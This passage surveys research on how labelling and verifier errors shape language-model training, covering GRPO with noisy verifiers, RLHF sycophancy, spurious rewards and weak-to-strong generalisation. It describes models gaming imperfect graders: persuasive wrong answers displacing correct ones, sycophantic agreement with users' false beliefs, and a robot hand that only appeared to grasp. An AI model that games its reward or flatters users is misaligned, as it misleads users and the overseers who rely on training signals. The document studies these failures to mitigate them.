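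Dawid and Skene's approach also needs several labels per question, and developers often pay for only one. Ghiasvand and colleagues solve this by estimating reliability while training the language model, so that the model's own predictions take the place of the other labellers. For a question with $K$ possible answers, they assume that labeller $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability

$$e_i\,P(y) + \frac{1-e_i}{K}$$

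where $P(y)$ is the model's own probability for $y$ and $e_i$, between 0 and 1, is the labeller's expertise. The training program adjusts the model and the expertise values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

The formula splits each label's probability between two explanations, expertise and guessing, and the label influences the model only in proportion to expertise's share. For example, a question might have four options, and the model might give the chosen label a probability of 5%. If the labeller's expertise is 0.9, expertise contributes 0.045 to the label's probability and guessing contributes 0.025, so the label has 64% of its full influence. If the labeller's expertise is 0.2, the contributions are 0.01 and 0.2, so the label has 5% of its full influence.

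Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on real crowd labels for tasks such as spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They compared it with alternatives including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. On the three datasets where labellers varied widely in quality, it beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers had built these datasets from the most and least accurate labellers available, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary workforce. The language models were also small, with at most 780 million parameters.

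The method gives each labeller a single expertise value, or one per task in an extended version, so it can't represent somebody who is reliable about most years and wrong about 1900. If nearly all labellers share the misconception, the model learns it too, and the method then rates the people who hold it as experts.

### When approval points the wrong way

In RLVR, and wherever people rate single answers, the label is an acceptance or a rejection, so false positives and false negatives can have different rates. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how these rates affect a model trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO draws a group of answers to one prompt and gives each a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.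 Training makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers, TPR the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) and FPR the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). The average reward is $(1-w)\,\text{TPR} + w\,\text{FPR}$. Subtracting it leaves correct answers with $w\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ on average and wrong answers with $-(1-w)\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$. The difference between the two is

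$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

which statisticians know as Youden's index. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If the verifier accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.4 and wrong answers die out. If it accepts both equally often, $J$ is zero and the model drifts without improving. If it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, $J$ is negative, and training drives accuracy down to zero. (In the researchers' own experiments, which used artificial errors, learning did reverse near $J = 0$.) For a verifier that errs at the same rate $\varepsilon$ in both directions, $J$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$,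 the factor by which random flips shrink a preference.

As long as $J$ is positive, the verifier's errors affect how long learning takes but not where it ends. False negatives delay learning more than false positives do. Once the model is mostly right, a verifier that never rejects a correct answer gives nearly every answer in the group the same reward. The standard deviation of the rewards is then small, and dividing by it magnifies the penalty on the occasional wrong answer that the verifier catches. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the rewards keep varying and this magnification disappears. Rad and colleagues calculate that ten times as much training eventually cuts the share of wrong answers a hundredfold without false negatives, but only tenfold with them. Even a perfect verifier cannot help with a question that the model never answers correctly, because training has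 no correct answer to reinforce.

The equation uses a single false-positive rate for all wrong answers. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift as the model changes, in which case $J$ gives only the current direction of learning. A training run that starts well can then fail because of this drift.

### A good average is not enough

Suppose that at the start of training, half of a model's answers are correct, and labellers accept 70% of those. Another 47.5% are plainly wrong, and labellers accept 10% of those. The remaining 2.5% are wrong but persuasive, perhaps because they cite an impressive source that doesn't support the claim, and labellers accept 80% of those.

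An audit of these labels would be reassuring. Labellers judge 78% of answers correctly. Their false-positive rate is 13.5%, so $J$ is 0.565, far above zero. Fewer than 10% of their errors involve a persuasive answer.

If we now train the model with the acceptance rate as the reward, the ideal result is again $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, so a lower $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

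| $\beta$ | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Accepted by labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 41.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 21.2% | 4.5% | 57.7% |
| 0.15 | 89.7% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 69.9% |
| 0.05 | 73.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 72.7% |
| 0.02 | 11.9% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 78.8% |

At first, training removes the plainly wrong answers, and accuracy rises from 50% to about 90%. But the remaining wrong answers are increasingly the persuasive ones, so the false-positive rate rises too. When $\beta$ is about 0.15, the false-positive rate reaches 70%, the same as the acceptance rate for correct answers. At that point $J$, measured on the model's current answers, is zero, and further optimisation makes the model less accurate. The approval rate improves in every row, so a developer who watched only that rate would see no sign of a problem.

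The decline depends on the small difference between 80% and 70%, which the exponential magnifies. At $\beta = 0.05$, this difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of persuasive to correct answers by $e^2$, or about 7.4. At $\beta = 0.02$, it multiplies the ratio by $e^5$, or about 148. Making persuasive answers rarer at the start gives limited protection. If they start at 2.5% of answers, they become as common as correct ones when $\beta$ is about 0.033. If they start at 0.025%, this happens when $\beta$ is about 0.013.

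Correcting for the average error rates doesn't help either. For accept-or-reject labels, the correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by $J$. If errors had nothing to do with content, this would give correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0 on average. Here it gives correct answers 1.00, plainly wrong ones −0.06 and persuasive ones 1.18. The order stays the same and the differences get bigger, so at $\beta = 0.05$ the persuasive share would be 63% instead of 27%.

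The numbers are invented, and the formula describes the ideal result of training, which real runs only approximate. The example shows that this kind of failure can happen despite a good average, but not how often real labellers prefer some kind of wrong answer to a right one.

### When RLHF amplifies sycophancy

One kind of wrong answer that people may prefer is an answer that agrees with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when RLHF makes a model more likely to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed. For each such prompt, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. If $q$ is the probability that the original model agrees, training changes that probability by

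$$\frac{q(1-q)\left(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\right)}{Z}$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Sycophancy grows exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$.

When optimisation is weak, this reduces to comparing average rewards, so sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When optimisation is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average of the exponentials, as the persuasive answers did in the example. Shapira and colleagues give an opposite case, in which weak optimisation increases sycophancy and strong optimisation reduces it, because a few correcting answers have exceptionally high rewards.

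They also note that the factor $q(1-q)$ is close to zero for a model that is sure of the facts and almost never agrees with a false belief, so there is little sycophancy to amplify. This is reassuring only while optimisation is moderate, because the persuasive answers in the example started at 2.5% and still took over.

Only labellers' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can tilt the reward towards agreement. The relevant quantity is the log-odds that labellers pick the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If they don't, the average must exceed a margin that depends on how badly the formula fits before we can safely conclude that the reward favours agreement.

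The average log-odds can favour one kind of answer even when labellers pick the other more often. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat the correction in 70% of comparisons, while the other 20% are crude flattery and win only 2% of the time. Labellers then pick agreement 56% of the time, but the average log-odds is −0.10, so the learned reward favours correction on average. Very weak optimisation would therefore reduce sycophancy slightly. But with $\beta$ at 1, a model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 65% of the time, because training drops the crude flattery and keeps the agreeing answers that usually win.

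The bias also depends on the prompt, which makes it hard to remove by balancing the dataset. Labellers who like to see users affirmed will favour whichever side of a debate the user is on, so a dataset with equal numbers of users from both sides still trains the model to agree with whoever is asking.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers, since she may hold the mistaken belief that her prompt expresses. They don't test this. If they are right, ratings such as the thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT are a riskier source of labels than the judgements of hired labellers, because the people who click also wrote the prompts.

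To see how common the tilt is, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or an unfounded challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. The 30–40% figure is uncertain because the instructions used to produce agreement may also have produced a warmer or more confident style, which reward models may score higher whether or not the answer agrees with the user.

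Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from growing. It subtracts a fixed amount, $\beta \log (m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}})$, from every answer that endorses a false belief, whenever that amount is positive. This keeps sycophancy at the original model's level but doesn't reduce it below that. To apply the change, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which users and models often express indirectly. She also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, which the labellers couldn't judge on hard questions.

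### Modelling what the labeller believes

The corrections so far adjust labels without considering why people chose them. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting each label according to what the labeller believed she was seeing. They cite a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the camera's angle made this look like a grasp. Ordinary training treats the approval as evidence that people like the hand being in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the labellers believed they saw a grasp could treat the same approval as evidence that they like grasping.

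In the formal version, a labeller cares about certain features of what the AI does and gives each a value $v_k$. Let $f_k$ be how strongly feature $k$ is really present, and $b_k$ how strongly she believes it to be present. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_k f_k v_k \qquad\qquad \text{her rating} = \sum_k b_k v_k$$

Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows the features, the true strengths and the beliefs. The ratings then give the developer a set of equations for the unknown values $v_k$. After solving them, she can calculate the true value of any behaviour, including behaviour that the labeller misjudges.

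The equations may have more than one solution. Suppose a labeller believes that every confident answer is correct and every hesitant one is wrong. We can then learn from her ratings only the sum of the values she places on correctness and confidence. If she rates confident answers at 1, she may value correctness at 1 and confidence at 0, or the reverse. Both possibilities fit all her ratings, but an answer that is confident and wrong is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the set of all differences in true value that would leave every rating unchanged.

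More ratings of the same kind don't reduce the ambiguity, but a different kind of example can. If the labeller sees a hesitant answer that she can check herself, recognises it as correct, and rates it at 1 as well, then she values correctness at 1 and confidence at 0. In general, the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the examples are varied enough that weighted sums of them can reproduce every combination of features that can really occur. Her beliefs need not be accurate, but the developer has to know what they are.

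That last requirement is the hardest to meet because, as Lang and Forré acknowledge, nobody has a list of the features people use, let alone a record of what they believe about each answer. They prove that a richer model can replace an exact model of the labeller if weighted sums translate its features into hers in a way that matches her beliefs, and if its own equations leave no ambiguity. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such features, but they report no experiment.

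The theory also assumes that labellers give exact numerical ratings without accidental errors, though an appendix treats a special case with comparisons. The approach looks most promising for known illusions, such as a misleading camera angle, where a developer can say in advance what people will wrongly believe. For an answer that nobody can check, the developer would have to know both what the labeller believes and what is true, and if she knew what is true, she could label the answer herself.

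## Experiments that add known errors to the training signal

The theorems about wrong labels each assume a pattern of error. In injected-error experiments, researchers add errors to the labels in a pattern they choose, then compare a model trained on the corrupted labels with one trained on the originals.

### Flipped preference pairs

Im and Li tested their theorem by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, to tell statements that fit a persona from statements that don't. They flipped different shares of the labels and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. They also compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use other penalties. If $z$ is the reward gap between the recorded winner and the recorded loser, the penalties are

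$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(z) \qquad \text{IPO: } \left(z-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-z)$$

Flipped labels affect the size of the learned gap differently under each penalty. Suppose everybody agrees that A is better than B, and a researcher then flips 20% of the labels. Under DPO, the gap settles at 1.39, whereas with clean labels it would grow without limit. Under IPO, it settles at 0.3 instead of 0.5. Under SLiC, it still reaches 1, the point at which the penalty on a clean label disappears. All three methods still rank A above B.

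Accuracy fell with more flips, and how quickly it fell depended on how the statements were distributed in the model's internal representation, as the theorem predicts. But this test measures only ranking, so it would hardly show the benefit of the corrected penalties, which change the size of the gaps. Researchers have to score what the trained model writes to measure that benefit.

### Crossing J = 0

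Experiments on RLVR do score what the model writes. Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that the sign of $J$, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, determines whether training makes a model better or worse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates, independently for each program.

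The researchers trained the model for 1,410 steps, repeated each setting five times and measured the share of 594 new problems it solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
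| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose wherever $J$ was positive, barely changed at zero and collapsed at −0.1. The training software may have contributed to the collapse. It gives no reward to answers that exceed the length limit, and a worsening model may write such answers, which would lower the effective $J$ further.

The runs were too short to test the other half of the prediction, that a noisy verifier slows training without lowering final accuracy. With $J$ at 0.3, the model had improved less than half as much as in the clean run when training stopped. It was still improving, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether it would have caught up.

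In the two rows with $J$ at 0.3, the verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs did less harm than the one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. The same equation explains both this and the earlier result it seems to contradict, that false negatives delay learning more in the long run. The speed of learning is proportional to $J/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When 12.8% of programs are correct, the verifier with false negatives accepts about 4% of all programs, so $s$ is 0.19. The verifier with false positives accepts about 74%, so $s$ is 0.44. The model trained with the first verifier should therefore learn about 2.3 times as fast. This advantage disappears once half the programs are correct, and then reverses. Which error is worse therefore depends partly on how good the model already is, though the calculation is only a rough guide because it treats all problems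 as equally hard.

### How much random error a model tolerates

Other experiments with random flips gave very different results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and traces many of the differences to how researchers set up the training.

The effect of reversing rewards depends heavily on the base model. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. With 50% of rewards reversed, it failed to learn, as the theory predicts for $J=0$. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

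The effect also depends on whether researchers flip the rewards for whole groups of answers or for single answers. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards for up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If every answer in a group is correct, flipping all the rewards still leaves no differences, so the model doesn't change. Flipping only one makes that correct answer look worse than the others.

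In a third study, by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues had set to zero. Under a KL penalty, a model stops improving when the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the original model. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so the model stops at a lower accuracy, and longer training may not close the gap. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, a cap on how much one update can change the probability of what the model wrote. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

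### The dispute over Spurious Rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards decided by a coin flip can improve a model's test scores, even though such rewards have a $J$ of zero and so should teach it nothing. In its experiments, GRPO training raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones.

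Their explanation is that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. Clipping limits how much one round of training can raise or lower a probability, typically to 20% in either direction. If the model chooses an option 90% of the time, the upper limit would be 108%, which a probability can't reach, but the lower limit of 72% still applies. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but for this option clipping cuts off only the downward pushes, so on average its probability rises. Rare options don't get this advantage, because both limits apply to them.

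Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing code without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues also report that rewards that help Qwen often fail to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of open models. They don't regard the gains from random rewards as a real improvement in ability, and recommend testing training methods on several model families.

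Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen had memorised the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a set of problems released later, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. On this account, the random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

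To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The experiment supports the memorisation explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new problems, which are long sums with decimals, differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways. A habit such as reasoning in code might help with one kind of problem but not the other.

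Some of the gain may not need training. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much worse when they wrapped questions in its official chat format. Training with random rewards mostly restored the score it had without that format. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with its default prompt.

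Other researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the study found that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal and that models other than Qwen improved. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. But it counts any question the model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it partly assumes the memorisation it sets out to explain.

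Clipping and memorisation could both be involved, because clipping could strengthen a habit that leads to a memorised answer. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. They report that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release. Whatever the cause, a higher MATH-500 score for this model is weak evidence that it learned mathematics from a reward.

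### Answer keys that are wrong

Shao and colleagues also trained on rewards that were meant to be wrong rather than random. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve a set of problems and used its wrong answers as the answer key. Training on this key raised the model's MATH-500 score by as much as 24 points. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the result is invalid because many of the answers treated as wrong were correct.

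Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. To clean the data, they asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem. They then looked for matches among the supposedly wrong answers, first with a program and then with GPT-5 as a judge.

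The researchers checked samples of 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and revised its instructions when they found errors. They found none in the last sample, which puts the true error rate below about 3%. The process removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. A correct label could have stayed in the "wrong" set if GPT-5 Pro missed a valid answer, whereas listing an invalid one only led to a discarded problem.

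A model trained on the cleaned key of wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting a final answer in a box. When each model had several attempts at a problem, the one trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers in the key, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Some of the test problems appeared after Qwen's release, so memorisation is less of a concern than it would be with MATH-500 alone.

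Zhu and Kang then made half of the key wrong and tried five newer algorithms:

- Dr. GRPO removes a bias in how GRPO weights answers.
- TIS corrects for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model.
- DAPO skips groups in which every answer gets the same reward.
- SAPO adapts the clipping.
- PGFC is a correction for noisy verifiers by Cai and colleagues, to which Zhu and Kang gave the true error rate.

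All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers. None beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same half-wrong answer key by more than 2 points across all the tests (elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 1 point).

None of these algorithms can identify which answers in the key are wrong. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so $J$ is negative for that question. PGFC applies one error rate to the whole dataset, so it treats this question like any other. The model also found the errors easily because it already tended to make those mistakes. It earned 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one.

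Corrections have worked better when the errors were false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that when a verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction by Cai and colleagues raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi see a similar limit in work on preferences, where a leading noise-robust method sometimes did much worse when the noise depended on features of the options. In those cases, a method with no explicit correction often did better.

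Zhu and Kang's last experiment used mistakes people had made in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries meant to answer them. In a random sample of 600 pairs, they found errors in 372 (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original sample and, separately, on the corrected one. The models trained on the original sample scored 5.7–12.1% lower on a test whose answers a separate group had corrected. PGFC didn't consistently help here either.

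### Tests that accept the same wrong program every time

Unit tests also make errors that repeat. If a set of tests misses the mistake in a wrong program, that program will pass every time, and training will keep rewarding it. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by contrast, Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors throughout training, so many of them could cancel out.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of gaps in tests that developers actually use. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and a later project wrote about 105 more for each problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps, five times with the original tests and five times with the additional tests instead. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons before collecting the data. One criterion set in advance was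 that a loss on new problems would count as harmless only if it was shown to be below 1.5 points.

The models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. The upper limit of the estimated drop was 0.75 points, well within the margin. The extra reward overstated the models' ability during training but did little measurable damage to it.

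The structure of GRPO explains part of this. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes the tests, both get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes, and programs with those mistakes didn't become a larger share of the accepted programs during training.

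The test results also overstate the number of real errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because the additional tests were faulty or used invalid inputs. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect verifiers, and the small difference between them doesn't show how either would compare with a perfect one.

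The errors were also unevenly spread across problems. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model to check which problems had weak tests. On the 77 problems flagged this way, 46% of the programs accepted in training failed the additional tests, compared with 2% on the other problems. On new problems with weak tests, the models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse. Zhang looked for this difference only after seeing the data, and it depends heavily on a handful of problems.

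Two other small models showed the same pattern of concentrated errors. But all three had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model or a longer run might write wrong programs that these models never did.

### Why the same error rate does different damage

Lv and colleagues' model failed to learn when half of its rewards were reversed, while Zhu and Kang's models lost 3 to 7 points when half of the answer key was wrong. Both experiments could be described as "50% noise", but their verifiers behaved very differently.

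Reversing half of the rewards makes the verifier accept correct and wrong answers equally often, so $J$ is zero. If half of the answer key is wrong, the verifier still accepts half of the correct answers, but it accepts a wrong answer only when that answer matches the wrong key. If a fifth of the model's wrong answers to questions with a wrong key match it, the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, and $J$ is 0.4. The model still learns something from the questions with correct keys.

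When every answer in the key is wrong, $J$ is negative on every question, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that accuracy on those questions falls to zero. Zhu and Kang's models scored far above zero on new questions, possibly because the wrong answers to different questions have little in common, so a model can learn them without learning to answer wrongly in general. In Rad and colleagues' experiment with $J$ at −0.1, wrong programs of every kind earned more reward than correct ones, and what the model learned from this did carry over to new problems.

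Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger those errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can trigger can stop its progress or make it collapse. Their conclusion rests on a narrow set of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Memorised tests may also have affected some of the results.

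### From automatic verifiers to human labellers

The results for random flips apply to accidental clicks. They are less informative about labellers' mistakes on hard questions, because most of these experiments flip labels on easy and hard cases at the same rate.

Errors also affect RLHF differently from RLVR. In RLVR experiments like those by Rad and colleagues, a program that gets a wrong verdict by chance may get the right one the next time. In RLHF, the reward model stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so any error it has learned repeats throughout training, as do errors caused by a gap in a set of tests. The reward model can also extend an error to new prompts, while a wrong answer in an answer key directly affects only one question.

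A labeller who reads the whole answer may also be swayed by its tone, which the model can change on any question. An automatic verifier checks only the final answer against an answer key, so a model can't gain reward from it by sounding confident.

The BIRD experiment comes closest to training on flawed human judgments, because people made the errors and correcting them clearly improved the models. But those people wrote reference answers rather than judging answers that a model had learned to make persuasive.

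## Experiments in which a weak model stands in for the human labeller

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one. The weaker model's errors come from a real inability to judge the answers, and researchers still have ground truth to score both models against.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study what happens when models produce work that people can't check, such as a million lines of complicated code. They had no such model to test, so they used a small model in place of the person and a large model in place of the one that outperforms people.

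### The performance gap recovered

The researchers first train the small model, the teacher, on ground truth for some task. They then train the large model, the student, only on the teacher's predictions for new examples, which are the weak labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on ground truth. This copy's score is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to do.

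The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%. The student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. If it had only matched the teacher, the PGR would be 0. The same PGR can come from a gap of 20 points or of 2, and when the gap is small, a little noise in the scores changes the PGR a lot.

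Training rewards the student for reproducing its teacher's labels, errors included, and with unlimited data it should end up reproducing them perfectly, so it isn't obvious why it should beat its teacher. Burns and colleagues hoped that the student, a large model, would already represent the task well internally from its earlier training on text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably also represent whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to indicate which question the model should answer. If the correct answers are easier for the model to fit than the teacher's errors, it will mostly learn the correct answers in a short training run.

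### Why results differed between tasks

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task: 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, chess puzzles where the model has to find the best move, and human preference pairs that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

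| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | over 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often over 0.5 for the largest students | the confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size | a chain of intermediate teachers |
| ChatGPT preferences | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | extra training on the text of the answers |

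Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different margins. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions but, with a given teacher, less of it on chess. Small steps in size worked well on chess, so the researchers placed two intermediate models between the weakest model and the final student, with each model teaching the next larger one. This improved results on chess, helped only a little on language and did nothing for preferences.

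The researchers leave open why the results were so much better on the language tasks than on the preferences. As one clue, before the weak-to-strong step they trained the models to predict the text of the conversations and answers in the preference data, without showing them which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR on preferences by 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. The student may therefore have struggled partly because it lacked a ready representation of what it was supposed to judge. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the extra text could have given away some information.

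The student can also train for too long. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the student had seen the whole dataset once, because the student had begun to fit the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on preferences and 15 on language questions, but a developer can only find that moment by checking the student against ground truth. With the extra text training and ideal stopping, the PGR on preferences reached 0.3 to 0.4.

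The form of the labels may also explain some of the difference. The language teacher passed on probabilities, which showed the student where the teacher was uncertain, while the chess teacher passed on only its top-ranked move. In the preference task, the "ground truth" was itself a set of human comparisons, so the score measures how well the student predicts human judgements, including mistaken ones. A student that judged answers better than the labellers did would be marked wrong wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

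### The confidence loss

A student trained in the ordinary way gets a penalty whenever it contradicts the teacher, even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues added a term to the penalty that rewards the student for being confident in its own verdicts. In a simplified form, the combined penalty is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L(\text{weak label}) + \alpha\,L(\text{student's own verdict})$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's verdict. Suppose the student gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, while the teacher gives it 40%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 40%, so its verdict changes to "false". With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the penalty is lowest at $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.64$, so the student keeps its verdict. If the teacher is nearly certain and gives the statement only 5%, the lowest point is 0.43 and the student changes its mind. The extra term lets the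 student overrule a hesitant teacher, but a teacher that is confidently wrong still gets its way.

On the language questions, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and the largest student. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 after learning from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2.

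The improvement came mainly from students copying fewer of the teacher's errors. A student that got everything right would agree with a 60%-accurate teacher on exactly 60% of questions. Under ordinary training, students often agreed with their teachers on noticeably more questions than the teachers got right, so they had learned some of the mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mostly on questions the teacher got wrong.

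The method depends on the student already having better judgement than the teacher. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it sometimes hurt performance when the two models were close in size. Burns and colleagues describe all their methods as proofs of concept, since none worked in every setting.

### When disagreement with the teacher is a gain

In the earlier example, the teacher got 60 questions out of 100 right and the student got 75. The student might have reached that score by contradicting 25 of the teacher's 40 wrong answers and 10 of its 60 right ones. The disagreements raised the score because most were on questions the teacher got wrong. A developer without ground truth can see that the two models disagree on 35 questions but can't tell which model is right on each one.

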